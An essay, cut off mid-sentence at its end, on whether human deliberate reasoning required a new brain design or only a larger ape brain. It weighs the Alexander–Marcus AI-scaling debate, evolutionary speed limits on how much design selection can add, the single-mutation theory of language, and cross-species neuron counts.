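# Did human deliberate reasoning need a new kind of brain, or a larger ape brain?

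## The argument and what it assumes

Humans can work through a problem step by step, keeping track of what they have found and what is left to do. They do this when they multiply large numbers, plan a journey with several connections or check whether a conclusion follows. No other living animal seems to do it nearly as much, and scientists disagree about how our ancestors gained the ability. It may have needed a new kind of brain, with tissue that computes in a way no ape's does, or it may have arisen as an ordinary ape brain grew larger.

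Those who think a larger ape brain was enough often argue that the human and chimpanzee lineages separated only a few million years ago, too recently for a new style of intelligence to have evolved. This short-time argument comes up mainly in disputes about whether machines can reach human-level reasoning by getting larger or need some new idea first, but its premises are about biology.

### Two kinds of thinking

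Psychologists often call the ability System 2. Daniel Kahneman explained the term through a contrast in *Of 2 Minds*, a chapter from his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. People who look at a photograph of an angry woman see at once that she is angry, and even expect her to say something unkind, without effort or any sense of having chosen to think it. Kahneman assigned such fast, automatic thinking to System 1.Onlookers need System 2 when they are asked to work out 17 × 24. They recognise a multiplication problem and can tell that 123 is far too small, but the answer (408) does not come to mind. To reach it, they have to recall the method they learned at school, follow it in order and hold the intermediate results in working memory, which keeps a few items ready for use. Their pupils dilate, their heart rate rises, and they could not safely do the calculation while turning left into dense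 traffic.

Subject matter does not determine whether a task uses System 1 or System 2. Kahneman counted answering 2 + 2, reading a billboard and, for a chess master, finding a strong move as System 1. Long practice makes slow tasks fast, so a correct answer alone cannot show that someone used System 2. An observer also needs to know how the person reached the answer, and this becomes a serious difficulty with animals.

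Kahneman regarded the two systems as useful fictions. He used "System 2 calculates products" as shorthand for saying that mental arithmetic is voluntary, takes effort and widens the pupils, not as an explanation of how people multiply. Dual-process theorists, who study the distinction, disagree about how much of a real difference this shorthand reflects. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* recounts that Keith Stanovich, who first proposed the labels with Richard West, has since switched to "Type 1" and "Type 2" processing. It also reports Melnikoff and Bargh's 2018 criticism that theorists have described Type 1 as efficient, unintentional, uncontrollable and unconscious, and Type 2 as the opposite on every count, although neither evidence nor theory confines each property to one type. An experienced driver, for example, steers both efficiently and intentionally.

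Psychologists can think that the properties cluster without believing in separate mechanisms. Scientific American's *Of Two Minds When Making a Decision* links areas of frontal cortex to controlled thinking and limbic regions to automatic thinking, but calls it "highly unlikely" that the brain has dedicated, independent subsystems for each. Some theorists treat System 2 as a virtual system, in which System 1 generates a step, the thinker experiences it as inner speech or a mental image, and that experience prompts System 1 to generate the next step.

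This dispute directly affects the short-time argument. A separate reasoning system with its own machinery would probably evolve slowly, while a loop that runs through System 1 and working memory would require much less evolutionary change. Anyone who starts by describing System 2 as such a loop has therefore assumed a good part of the conclusion before considering any dates.

### The ancestor and the date

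Humans and chimpanzees both descend from an ape population, their last common ancestor, that lived roughly six to eight million years ago, though people who make the argument tend to speak of a change "from chimps to humans". Oxford University Press' *Chapter 21 Summary*, a companion to a textbook on evolution, puts the split at about 7 million years ago, and an older Live Science report, *Chimps More Like Humans than Apes*, gave 5 to 7 million. The Live Science report also covered a DNA analysis in which chimpanzees had evolved faster than humans. A living chimpanzee is therefore only a stand-in for the ancestor. If chimpanzees lack an ability, the ancestor may have lacked it too, or the chimpanzee lineage may have lost it.

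The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. Both sides accept this but disagree about how much of human thought it can explain.

### Two versions of the argument

The essayist Scott Alexander made the argument in 2022, in an exchange with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had been collecting mistakes made by the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Marcus took the mistakes as a sign that these systems had no internal model of the world and that researchers should look beyond making them larger. Alexander suggested that a large, loosely organised mass of neurons, living or artificial, could learn simple patterns first, such as edges in an image, then more complicated ones, and with enough size and experience arrive at something resembling logic. A special faculty might not have to be added.

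Human evolution seemed to him to fit this picture. For hundreds of millions of years no lineage could do certain difficult things, and then one became good at them in "an evolutionary eyeblink". He thought some five million years was enough time to scale up a chimpanzee's brain a bit but not to invent a fundamentally new architecture. He allowed that the architecture might have changed a little, and he put his confidence in the whole picture at "close to 50-50". That is more than enough for his purpose, which was to show that Marcus could not rule scaling out, but it is far from enough to establish what actually happened.

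Alexander also drew some support from living people, who use a fairly consistent patch of the brain to read even though writing is far too recent for selection to have built a reading organ. He inferred that what a patch of cortex does depends largely on which senses, muscles and other brain areas lie near it, and less on inborn structure. The example shows that a new skill can appear without a new organ. It is weaker evidence for scaling, because people needed a script and a teacher to learn to read, rather than larger brains.

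He also put the questions that Marcus had asked GPT-3 to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against the model's 63%. He pointed out that a child of that age has every lobe and neurotransmitter an adult has. One child's score is only anecdotal evidence, but it is fair to say that poor reasoning need not mean a missing part. However, a five-year-old's brain is already close to adult size, so later gains in reasoning come mostly from maturation and learning.

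A reader later applied the argument to System 2 by name, in a comment on *What Is Man, That Thou Art Mindful Of Him?*, a satirical dialogue published on Alexander's site in 2025. The commenter was "not sure at all" but leaned towards the view that System 2 is System 1 put to slightly different use, because a few million years is too short for an entirely new paradigm of intelligence to evolve. "Unless chimps had a System 2", the commenter added, System 2 must be a sort of emergent property of a larger System 1. In the dialogue itself, Iblis, the devil, turns the standard complaints about language models against humanity and tells God that "Scaling chimpanzee brains has failed." The joke adds no evidence, because it works only for readers who already believe that scaling up ape brains succeeded.

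The commenter's other biological reason was that humans have no new-looking lobe that might house a new style of thought. Deliberate thinking relies on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain, but the neurons there look much like those elsewhere. Brain tissue also seems fairly general-purpose, since in people blind from birth, the area that would have served vision takes on other work, such as hearing. The rest of the commenter's case came from the behaviour of language models.

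### Five premises

Together the two versions yield an argument with five premises:

1. **The time was short.** Only six to eight million years separate living humans from the last common ancestor.
2. **New designs need long.** A new design, meaning a change in how a brain computes as opposed to more of the same tissue, takes far longer than that to evolve.
3. **The visible change is mainly size.** Human brains differ from ape brains chiefly in having more of everything.
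4. **There is no new organ.** Humans have no brain part without a counterpart in other apes.
5. **Apes lack System 2.** Neither living apes nor the last common ancestor could reason deliberately.

The conclusion is that System 2 came mainly from scaling, that is, from more of the same neural tissue.

The argument rules out a new brain design since the split because the time was short and new designs evolve slowly. If apes lack System 2, then it appeared after the split, without a new design. The argument then concludes by elimination that a larger brain must be responsible, since size is the main thing that changed. But it considers only changes that people are born with, and leaves out language and accumulated knowledge, which each child picks up from others, so all five premises could be true and the conclusion still false.

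The date is the hardest premise to overturn. Moving the split from five million years ago to eight lengthens the period by more than half, but it is still brief compared with the history of animal brains. If the period did turn out to be long enough for a new design to evolve, the argument from time would no longer rule one out. That would not show that one did evolve, and settling the question would require evidence from anatomy and genetics.

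The premise about how long a new design takes to evolve is much less certain. Its usual support is that evolution modifies what already exists. A writer in Nautilus quotes the biologist François Jacob's comparison of evolution to a tinkerer working with string and scraps of wood, and concludes that a human brain is "a primate brain, tweaked". This is a good reason to doubt a redesign from scratch, but it gives little reason to think that a tweak must have small effects. A slight change in how readily the connections between neurons strengthen might involve very few genes and still alter everything a brain learns. If something like that happened after the split, System 2 could depend on a new design, and tripling the size of an ape's brain without that change would not have produced it. Population geneticists can check this premise by estimating how much change selection could have achieved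 in the time.

The more the visible changes go beyond size, the weaker the conclusion becomes. If wiring, proportions or the pace of development also changed as the brain grew, scaling would explain only part of deliberate reasoning, and someone would have to work out how much before drawing lessons for anything else.

A new organ, however, would refute the argument, because it would show that a few million years was long enough to evolve one. Most of what biologists know suggests that no such organ exists. In Discover's *The 2% Difference*, a neurobiologist who had expected to find fundamental differences in the genes behind human and ape brains reports that they differ "hardly at all". The 2% is the rough difference between the two genomes, and it doesn't measure what each difference does. Even without a new organ, humans could have a new way of learning that operates across the whole cortex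 without changing its shape.

The premise that chimpanzees have a System 2 matters most for what the argument can prove about System 2 itself. If apes can deliberate even a little, and inherited that ability from our last common ancestor, System 2 is older than the split. The few million years since then would limit only how it grew. A new design could have evolved during the much longer history of monkeys and apes, and the short-time argument would not apply to it. Scaling might still explain why humans reason so much better than chimpanzees, but it would no longer follow that System 2 emerges when System 1 gets bigger, which was the commenter's point.

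### Marcus's reply

At the end of his essay, Alexander gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human ability in all areas, would arrive with only minor additions and no further paradigm shift. He gave a 66% chance that it would arrive without a paradigm shift built around deliberately added symbolic systems. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus read these figures as a 60% chance that AI needs some kind of shift and a 34% chance that it needs symbol manipulation, meaning explicit operations on stored propositions. Marcus's own figures were 90% and 80%.

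The conversion is slightly unfair to Alexander because both of his forecasts also required AGI to descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3, which he gave a 90% chance. Part of the 34% therefore covers cases where AGI does not descend from deep learning, so his chance for a symbolic shift was between 24% and 34%. Still, Alexander, who put forward the short-time argument, thought a further paradigm shift more likely than not.

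Marcus objected that he had never claimed proof. He argued that scaling had received a very expensive trial, and that the failures of large models were evidence that researchers should consider alternatives. He cited BIG-bench, a collection of tests by 442 authors, who found that larger models improved on many tasks but not on others and concluded that some problems would need "new approaches, rather than scale alone". He said he would post a video admitting that he had been wrong if a GPT-10 that was merely a bigger GPT-3 could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives.

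All of this concerns machines. Marcus dismisses Alexander's use of human reasoning errors because he thinks an AGI worth the name should improve on people where they are weak. But he neither accepts nor disputes the evolutionary premise that five million years was too short for a new architecture, so the exchange does not test it.

### What counts as a new paradigm

Marcus saw that the dispute depended on what "paradigm shift" means, and he defined it broadly as anything beyond scaling up existing kinds of network. A larger system that combined a language model with a readable and writable memory for symbolic propositions would count as a shift. Alexander allowed more change within a paradigm. For him, an AGI would not require a shift if it differed from the AI of 2022 about as much as that AI differed from the AI of 2015.

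In 2026 Alexander's site returned to the question with *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay about how much of a new paradigm AI would need. It shows past discoveries as a family tree, from the neural networks of the 1950s through deep learning (around 2010) and the transformer, the network design behind language models (2017), to models that reason in written steps (2024). The matter in dispute is where the path to AGI branches off. Yann LeCun, another prominent critic of language models, would keep deep learning but abandon language models, while Marcus would combine deep learning with something else. The essay then estimates a one-in-four chance of something as important as the transformer within three years, using the rule of thumb that the wait for the next advance of a given size tends to match the time since the last one. A single past interval is weak evidence for that estimate.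 The idea that novelty comes in degrees is more useful, and it also applies to brains.

For brains, "new paradigm" can mean at least three things. It may mean a new organ that other apes lack, much like the symbolic memory that Marcus wanted to add to language models. It may mean a new learning rule, which would change how experience alters the connections between neurons. In AI, the counterpart would be a different training method. Or it may mean a new use of old machinery. Long multiplication is an example, since nobody's brain changed design when people devised it. The commenter meant this third kind when describing System 2 as System 1 used differently, and gave the example of AI models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, a technique known as chain of thought.

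The short-time argument is strongest against a new organ, which would presumably need many coordinated genetic changes. It does not count against a new use of old machinery, which may need no genetic change and can spread by teaching within a few generations. A person could therefore accept every premise and still maintain that human reasoning began with a new paradigm, if a new use of old machinery qualifies as one. The AI dispute has the same ambiguity. Two people might watch a model work through a problem on a scratchpad and agree about everything it did, but disagree about whether the paradigm had shifted. The dates matter most for a new learning rule, because whether it could have evolved depends on how many genetic changes it would require and how many selection could have established in the time.

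## How much new design selection can add in a few million years

Natural selection works through differences in how many offspring individuals leave. Suppose each pair of parents has four young and the population stays the same size, so that on average two of the four leave no descendants. If luck alone decides which two, the next generation carries a random sample of the parents' genes. If the less fit tend to be the ones that leave none, genes that help survival and reproduction become more common, and the change can be larger when more individuals leave no descendants. Population geneticists have used this reasoning to estimate how much new design selection could add to a species in a given time. Their estimates bear directly on the premise that a new brain design needs longer than six to eight million years.

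### The speed limit

The usual unit for measuring new design is the bit, which here means one binary choice about an organism that selection has settled. Halving the possibilities settles one bit, so a species in which two of every four offspring fail to reproduce could gain at most one bit per generation, and one in which 14 of every 16 fail could gain at most three.

Motoo Kimura gave an early version of the limit in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He defined genetic information by how unlikely a genome would be to arise by chance. He showed that selection adds this information in proportion to the fitness a population loses while a better version of a gene replaces an older one. His preferred value for that loss gives about 0.3 bits per generation. He estimated that higher animals had gained about 100 million bits since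 the start of the Cambrian, about 500 million years ago.

Robert Worden's 1995 limit applies to bodies and behaviour instead of genes. In a postscript in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) explained his measure using eye colour. If half of one species has blue eyes and half has brown, while every member of another species has blue, the all-blue species has one more bit of what he calls genetic information in the phenotype (an organism's observable traits). A species whose members weigh 50 kg give or take 5 likewise has one more bit than a species whose members weigh 50 kg give or take 10. The measure adds up these contributions over every measurable trait. It describes a population, since one blue-eyed animal cannot show whether blue eyes are universal. It counts how narrowly selection has specified each trait, regardless of how much the trait matters.

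If each pair has N offspring on average, Worden's limit on the long-run gain is about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, or one bit for four offspring. The limit covers all traits together, so selection on the immune system leaves less for the brain. It can fail over short periods. For example, if moles had lost their eyes but kept the genes for building them, a descendant could regain eyes within a few generations. On average, though, the limit should hold for anything that selection has to build from scratch.

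For humans, six million years at 25 years per generation comes to 240,000 generations. At one bit per generation, with a tenth of the bits going to the brain, selection could have added 24,000 bits of brain design, or 3 kilobytes, about as much as 500 words of plain text. Starting from eight million years ago raises the total to 4 kilobytes. The one-tenth share is Worden's illustration, and nobody has measured it, but even if all the bits had gone to the brain, the total over six million years would be only 30 kilobytes.

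Worden applied the same rate to the entire history of animal brains. Animals have gone through perhaps 100 million generations in more than 500 million years, so at a tenth of a bit per generation, no animal's brain could contain more than about 10 million bits of design. The 24,000 bits available since the split are about a quarter of one percent of that total. Worden himself considered only the last two million years or so, when the human brain grew fastest. He concluded that people share about 99% of their brain design with other primates and that the larger brain reflects "more neural circuits, rather than different neural circuits".

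The one-bit rate cancels out of the comparison because both totals use it, leaving only the ratio of 240,000 generations to 100 million. The comparison still assumes that design built up steadily. The biologist George Williams argued in 1966 that most lineages reached their maximum complexity long ago and have since been replacing old adaptations with new ones. If he was right, an ape's brain may contain much less than 10 million bits, and whatever selection added after the split would be a larger share of the total.

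### What sex does to the limit

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay published a model in which a species can gain information much faster if it reproduces sexually. Each individual has a genome of G bits, each good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and then the less fit half dies. The population gains up to about one bit per generation when mutation supplies all the variation, as Worden would expect, but about the square root of G bits when parents mix their genomes.

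The square root comes from the spread between individuals. In a random population, individuals average G/2 good bits and typically differ from that average by an amount that grows with the square root of G, much as 10,000 coin tosses usually give within a hundred of 5,000 heads. Killing the worse half raises the average by roughly that typical difference. Recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes in their offspring, then creates new differences, so the next round of deaths can raise the average again.

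Worden assumed that the human genome holds about 100 million bits of information. For a genome of that size, MacKay's formula gives a rate of 10,000 bits per generation. At that rate, selection would perfect the whole genome in roughly 10,000 generations, or 250,000 years, so the model can't describe six million years of steady progress. It shows how fast selection can use variation already present in a population.

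Worden's main objection was that fitness is more like a product than a sum. Whether a protein folds into a working shape depends on how its parts interact, so switching letters of DNA one at a time could not steadily improve it. Cells extract energy through a cycle of chemical reactions, and if one enzyme in the cycle fails, the others are of little use. He thought the parts of a brain depend on each other even more, since one type of cell has to connect to a second type and avoid a third.

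However, multiplication alone would not restore the one-bit limit. In MacKay's model, the top half of individuals by rank survive, and multiplying many factors ranks individuals in the same order as adding the factors' logarithms. Worden's objection is strong where a single fault is close to fatal, or where a gene helps only in combination with certain others. That may well describe a new organ, but it poorly describes traits such as height, which thousands of genes each raise or lower slightly.

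Worden also worked through an innovation that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%. Practically no individual would have all 40 bits right by chance, so he divided the innovation into ten stages of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2%. About one individual in 16 has the first 4 bits right at the start, and these individuals take about 130 generations to become half the population. Ten stages in a row take 1,300 generations, or 0.03 bits per generation. He could think of no way for sex to speed this up. But the stages have to happen in sequence only if each depends on the one before. Otherwise, all ten can spread at once, and recombination brings them together in the same individuals.

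A failed calculation in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007) illustrates the same point. Yudkowsky tried to work out how much information selection can protect from copying errors, but the simulation he wrote to check his argument gave a different answer. He had reasoned that each harmful mutation eventually causes one death, that mammals can sustain about one bit of selection per generation, and that copying spoils about one DNA letter in 100 million. These premises seemed to imply that a mammal could maintain at most 100 million meaningful letters, or 25 megabytes.

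Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, rewrote the program and found that the information a population could maintain rose with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Halving the rate therefore quadrupled the information, whereas Yudkowsky's argument implied that it would double. Another reader found that, at a mutation rate of 0.1, an asexual population kept about 6 good bits and a randomly mating one kept 20. When the reader halved the rate, the asexual population kept 12 or 13, roughly the doubling that Yudkowsky's argument implied.

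A summary on the discussion forum LessWrong identifies the mistake. Even if one mutation leads to one death, a single death can remove many mutations, because individuals with the largest number of harmful mutations are the most likely to die or fail to reproduce. If individuals carry 100 such mutations on average, those in the worse half of the population each have around ten more than those in the better half, and these extra mutations disappear together. Sexual reproduction keeps producing individuals who carry more than the average number.

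Wei Dai also offered an exam puzzle that helps explain why MacKay and Worden arrived at such different limits. Alice has to answer 100 true-or-false questions on a subject she knows nothing about. Bob has seen the answers but can send her only one bit. If he sends the answer to one question, she can expect 50.5 correct answers. If he tells her whether "true" or "false" is the more common answer, and she gives it every time, she can expect about 54, because the bit slightly raises her odds on every question. MacKay was counting the equivalent of correct answers, while Worden was counting something closer to the bits Bob sends.

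Yudkowsky withdrew his 25-megabyte figure but still thought that about one bit per generation fit the record, because nobody sees species gaining thousands of bits per generation. This was an impression, which he didn't support with measurements. On the other side, the simulations' assumptions favored sexual reproduction, because they removed exactly the least fit half every time and let each gene act independently.

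### A general bound

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that covers both kinds of result. They define information by comparing how a population evolves under selection with how it would evolve without selection. If the same stretch of evolution were repeated many times and the same DNA letter turned up at a certain place in every run, where chance alone would have left any of the four, selection would have stored two bits there. If selection only made one letter somewhat more likely, it would have stored a fraction of a bit.

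They also defined the cost of selection, C, which measures how unequal reproductive success is. For each genotype, let x be its share of the population and w its fitness divided by the average fitness. C is the sum of x · w · log₂ w over all genotypes. It is zero if everyone reproduces equally. If half the population breeds equally and the other half not at all, each breeder has a relative fitness of 2 and C is one bit.

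Under Kimura's and Worden's limits, the information a population gains cannot, in effect, exceed its cost of selection, C. Hledík and colleagues proved that the gain per generation is at most k · N · C, where N is now the population size and k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual species in which selection acts on both parents. This limit is about N times the older one, and N was around 10,000 for early humans.

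Population size matters because selection influences every drawing of a parent for the next generation, and there are N or 2N drawings. Strong selection wastes most of that influence. Suppose one individual in 100 carries a new gene variant. By chance alone, the variant has a 1 in 100 probability of eventually taking over. Selection can make this certain by letting only the carrier reproduce, which stores log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. The cost of selection is also 6.6 bits, because selection has forced the same result on all 100 drawings. This ratio of one bit per unit of cost explains the older limits, since Kimura and Worden left chance out of their models.

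Weak selection is far more efficient. Chance alone would eventually either spread the variant to every member of the population, which is called fixation, or eliminate it. Selection that slightly raises the odds of fixation can change the outcome without controlling each step, and it can store up to N bits per unit of the cost of selection. A single gene under such weak selection holds only a small fraction of a bit, but a trait that depends on thousands of genes can hold a lot. In one of the team's simulations, 40 individuals had 1,000 genes each, and the good version of every gene raised fitness by 1%. Selection maintained less than a tenth of a bit per gene but 88 bits in total, at a cost of about a thousandth of a bit per generation.

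The computer scientist Chris Watkins reached a similar view in *Precision of adaptation* by treating evolution as a communication channel. Sexual evolution has a much higher capacity than asexual evolution, but only a genetic code that spreads its information over many genes can use that capacity.

This greatly raises the limit for the human lineage. Hledík and colleagues calculated that a population of 10,000, with a modest selection cost of 0.03 bits per generation, could in principle gain 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations that would be 600 million bits, a tenth of the raw capacity of the human genome. Over the 240,000 generations since the split, if a tenth of the gain again went to the brain, its share would be about 14 million bits, or 1.8 megabytes, which is more than Worden allowed for the entire design of any animal's brain.

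So one bit per generation is not a general limit for sexual species, and the 3 kilobytes are an estimate for one kind of selection. Arithmetic alone neither rules out a large amount of new brain design since the last common ancestor nor shows that there was any. Hledík and colleagues wrote of their own figure that "this is unlikely to have happened", because some of the selection was probably strong and because changing conditions could have undone earlier gains. Much of selection also goes into removing new harmful mutations, which adds no new design. The real total could be below 3 kilobytes, but none of these calculations can determine it.

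### Changes that have to come in order

Selection can most easily store information as a slight bias in many genes that all affect the same trait, such as the size of an organ or how long it keeps growing. It is harder for selection to produce a device with interdependent parts. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the standard formulas for how a mutation spreads. A mutation that gives its carriers a fraction s more offspring has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to reach everyone in a population of N. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage therefore has a 6% chance of spreading, and would take about 768 generations to do so.

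Selection adds design more slowly when one mutation is useful only in the presence of another. Suppose mutation B gives a 5% advantage to individuals who also have mutation A, and only 1% of the population has A. B then helps one in a hundred of its carriers, so its average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is one in a thousand. In practice B spreads only after A has become common, and any mutation that depends on B spreads only after B has become common too.

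In a population of 10,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage takes about 600 generations to spread, so nearly 400 could spread one after another in six million years if there were no wait for each to occur. Ten thousand people carry 20,000 copies of each gene, and with one copying error per 100 million letters of DNA, a change to one particular letter occurs about once in 5,000 generations. Since each such change has only a 6% chance of spreading, the average wait for a successful one is about 83,000 generations, or two million years. A design that needed three particular letters to change in a fixed order would take the whole six million years.

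Few adaptations are so demanding. Usually many different mutations would do the same job, and some are already present in the population. Still, these figures support the premise that new designs take a long time to evolve, at least when they consist of many parts that are useless without each other. They give much less reason to think that a design needing one or two changes could not have evolved in a few million years.

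### A single mutation for grammar

Some linguists start from a similar shortage of time but reach the opposite conclusion from Alexander's, that a new design did evolve, because they think the design was very small. Bolhuis, Noam Chomsky and two others (2014) proposed that language rests on one new operation, called merge, and appeared only 70,000 to 100,000 years ago. Merge takes two elements and forms a set from them. It can combine "the" and "dog" into {the, dog}, then combine that set with "chased", and continue without limit. Robert Berwick and Chomsky later argued that the period was too short for more than one relevant mutation to arise and spread, so merge must have come from a single one.

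Worden believed that his speed limit refuted this account. He put the breeding population at about 10,000 people, or 2¹³, and supposed that merge needed 24 bits of new brain design. The chance that any one person had all 24 bits right is 2⁻²⁴, so the chance that someone in the population did is about 2⁻¹¹. He then said that one can safely dismiss any account that requires an event less likely than one in a billion.

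But 2⁻¹¹ is about 1 in 2,000, which is far more likely than one in a billion. The probability would be that low only if merge needed about 43 bits. The 1 in 2,000 figure also covers only one generation. If each generation counted as a fresh set of 10,000 attempts, we would expect about two people with merge in 100,000 years, or 4,000 generations. That estimate is too generous, because real generations inherit most of their genes and are not fresh attempts, but Worden's own numbers do not make the event incredible.

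His second argument was that if merge needed fewer than 24 bits, that would be "remarkably little new brain design" for something so important. Here he was only expressing surprise. Chomsky proposes that a very small change had very large effects, and a limit on the number of bits has no bearing on whether that is possible.

Worden preferred an account in which language developed over two million years, through sexual and social selection, by reusing abilities that primates already had. He gave this period as 10,000 generations, which would make each generation 200 years long. At 25 years per generation, it is 80,000 generations, so selection had eight times as many generations to act as he claimed.

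De Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020) gave the single-mutation theory a better test in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*. They accepted Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions for the sake of argument, including a population of at most 10,000 to 15,000 and a period of about 100,000 years. They then separated two probabilities that the debate had conflated: that a suitable mutation occurs, and that it spreads once it has occurred.

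Mutations could plausibly spread in the way either account requires. A mutation with a huge advantage, up to twice as many offspring, is likely enough to spread through the population and does so quickly. Mutations with smaller advantages are each less likely to spread and take longer, but several can spread at the same time, and if one disappears, another with a similar effect will probably arise.

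The difference lies in how often such mutations occur. Theory suggests that the benefits of helpful mutations follow an exponential distribution, in which large benefits are much rarer than small ones. To estimate how steeply the distribution falls, the team used measurements from viruses, which gave an average benefit between 1/53 and 1/37, and then chose 1/30 to avoid underestimating how common large benefits are. With that value, about 5% of helpful mutations give an advantage of at least 0.1, but only about one in ten trillion doubles the number of offspring. In the team's simulations, populations took several steps to reach a doubling, and almost every run included at least one fairly large step, with an advantage between 0.1 and 0.4. The team concluded that the most likely route was a moderate number of mutations of moderate effect.

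De Boer and colleagues acknowledge that viruses are an unreliable guide to human ancestors. Their exact odds could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and a one-step doubling would still be very unlikely. But the doubling is an assumption, which they took from the idea that merge transformed its first carrier's life. If merge brought only a small benefit at first, a single mutation would not be unusual. Experiments on recursion can test whether merge is the all-or-nothing operation its supporters describe.

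The result also counts against the idea that a short period permits only one change. A companion conference paper, *Analysis of mutation and fixation for language* (de Boer, 2020), stated that complex traits can evolve rapidly if populations are not too large and selection keeps acting in the same direction. If that is right, the fact that only a few million years were available does not by itself show that nothing new evolved.

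### Amount and importance

Even if selection had added only 3 kilobytes of design to the brain since the split, that design could still have had a large effect. Worden's measure assigns one bit to the choice between blue and brown eyes, and it would also assign one bit to a choice between two ways of learning. His conclusion that people have more circuits rather than different ones assumes that a small amount of design can have only a small effect.

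Learning rules show why that does not follow. One well-known rule strengthens the connection between two neurons whenever both are active at the same time. Its formula fits on one line, and a brain that used it would apply it at billions of connections. Genes don't contain formulas, so a mutation would have to work by changing a protein at the connections, or when and where cells make it. But the neurons and the cells that read the gene already exist, so the new instruction can be short. A few kilobytes could specify a new learning rule with a lot to spare.

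In the argument over his bound, Yudkowsky pointed out that the brain's core learning algorithms have to fit in the genome, while experience supplies the rest. One of his readers distinguished a genome's "message", the number of bits in it, from its "meaning", and suggested that the bits that enable people to read are worth more than the bits in a book.

De Boer and colleagues' analysis puts some limit on how important a mutation could be, because mutations that bring an enormous immediate benefit are extremely rare. But a mutation's benefit to its first carriers can be a poor guide to what it eventually makes possible. A mutation that made young apes slightly quicker to learn a sequence of actions might have given them 3% more offspring, and become essential to reasoning only much later, in a larger brain or among people who could talk. In a population of 10,000, it would have spread to everyone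 in about 15,000 years. Even if the mutation had to change one particular letter of DNA, with an average wait of two million years, there was time for it after the split.

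## Neuron counts across species

The short-time argument holds that humans differ from apes mainly in having larger brains. Researchers can test part of this by counting neurons, but until 2009 nobody had published a direct count for a whole human brain. Textbooks put the number at 100 billion. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel recounted that she and her fellow neuroscientist Roberto Lent asked senior colleagues in 2007 where the figure came from, and none could name an original study.

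### Counting nuclei

Most earlier estimates relied on stereology, in which researchers cut a brain region into thin slices, count the cells inside small frames at sampled points, and scale the count up to the volume of the whole region. Neuron density varies a lot from place to place, so an accurate estimate requires sampling enough places, which takes a long time in a large brain.

Herculano-Houzel and Lent's method, the isotropic fractionator, gets rid of the uneven packing by destroying the tissue. They preserve the brain chemically, divide it into its main parts and weigh them. They then grind each part in a detergent that breaks open the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. Each cell has one nucleus, so counting nuclei gives the number of cells. Shaking spreads the nuclei evenly through the liquid, so counting a few tiny samples under a microscope is enough to estimate the total. An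 antibody that attaches to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons but not of other cells, shows what share of the nuclei came from neurons. A few kinds of neuron lack NeuN, but according to *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, which applied the method to eight carnivores, they are too rare to affect comparisons between species. *All brains are made of this* notes that the totals also agree with those from careful stereology.

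The method grinds up the brain, which destroys every connection in it, so two brains with equal numbers of neurons but different learning rules would give the same count. This limitation matters for the short-time argument because counts can show that humans have more neurons than apes, but not that the neurons work in the same way.

### Scaling rules

The first counts showed that a heavier brain does not always have more neurons. The capybara, a giant rodent, has a 75-gram brain with 1.6 billion neurons, while a capuchin monkey's 52-gram brain has 3.7 billion.

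Brain mass increases faster with neuron count across rodent species than across primate species. Among rodents, brain mass rises roughly as the number of neurons to the power of 1.55, so a species with ten times as many neurons has a brain about 35 times as heavy. The average neuron, including its branches, is larger in rodent species with more neurons. Among primates, the exponent is about 1.06, so a species with ten times as many neurons has a brain only about 11 times as heavy. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain of about 35 kilograms.

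Later counts suggest that primates are unusual among mammals. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, compared several dozen mammals and found that in other groups, species with more neurons in the cortex have steadily lower neuron density there, while in primates the density hardly falls. A few species depart from their group's pattern. The raccoon has twice as many neurons as its brain size predicts, and the brown bear's cortex has about a quarter of the expected number.

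Monkeys and apes share the economical pattern, so it must be much older than the split between humans and chimpanzees. It may well count as a new design, but the human lineage inherited it. Over a few million years, evolution only had to enlarge a kind of brain that could already be enlarged efficiently.

### The human brain and the apes'

Herculano-Houzel derived the primate rule without human data, so it can be used to predict the human neuron count. A human brain of about 1,500 grams is 29 times as heavy as a capuchin's. Under the rule, it should have about 24 times (29 to the power of 1/1.06) the capuchin's 3.7 billion neurons, or about 90 billion. Her calculation, which used several primate species, gave 93 billion. The measured count averaged 86 billion across four men's brains.

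The match is worse in the cortex, the part of the brain that matters most for reasoning. The rule predicted 25 billion neurons there, and the count was 16 billion. Herculano-Houzel described this as slightly below expectations, but it is more than a third below. The cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain, had 69 billion neurons instead of the predicted 61 billion, which partly offset the shortfall in the cortex.

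Four brains are also a small sample. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, used them to calculate a 95% confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion neurons for the average in men. The only other whole-brain study Goriely found used the same technique on five elderly women and gave a range of 61 to 73 billion. The two ranges do not overlap, and differences in age, sex or brain weight do not clearly explain why. For the cortex alone, *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons.

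The figures for great apes are weaker still. In 2009 Herculano-Houzel had counted cells only in the cerebellum of some orangutans and one gorilla. She used the primate rules to work out how large the rest of the brain should be, and the answer matched the animals' real brains. This supports the idea that apes follow the rules, but it is not a count of their cortex. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues have since compared predictions from brain mass with the available counts:

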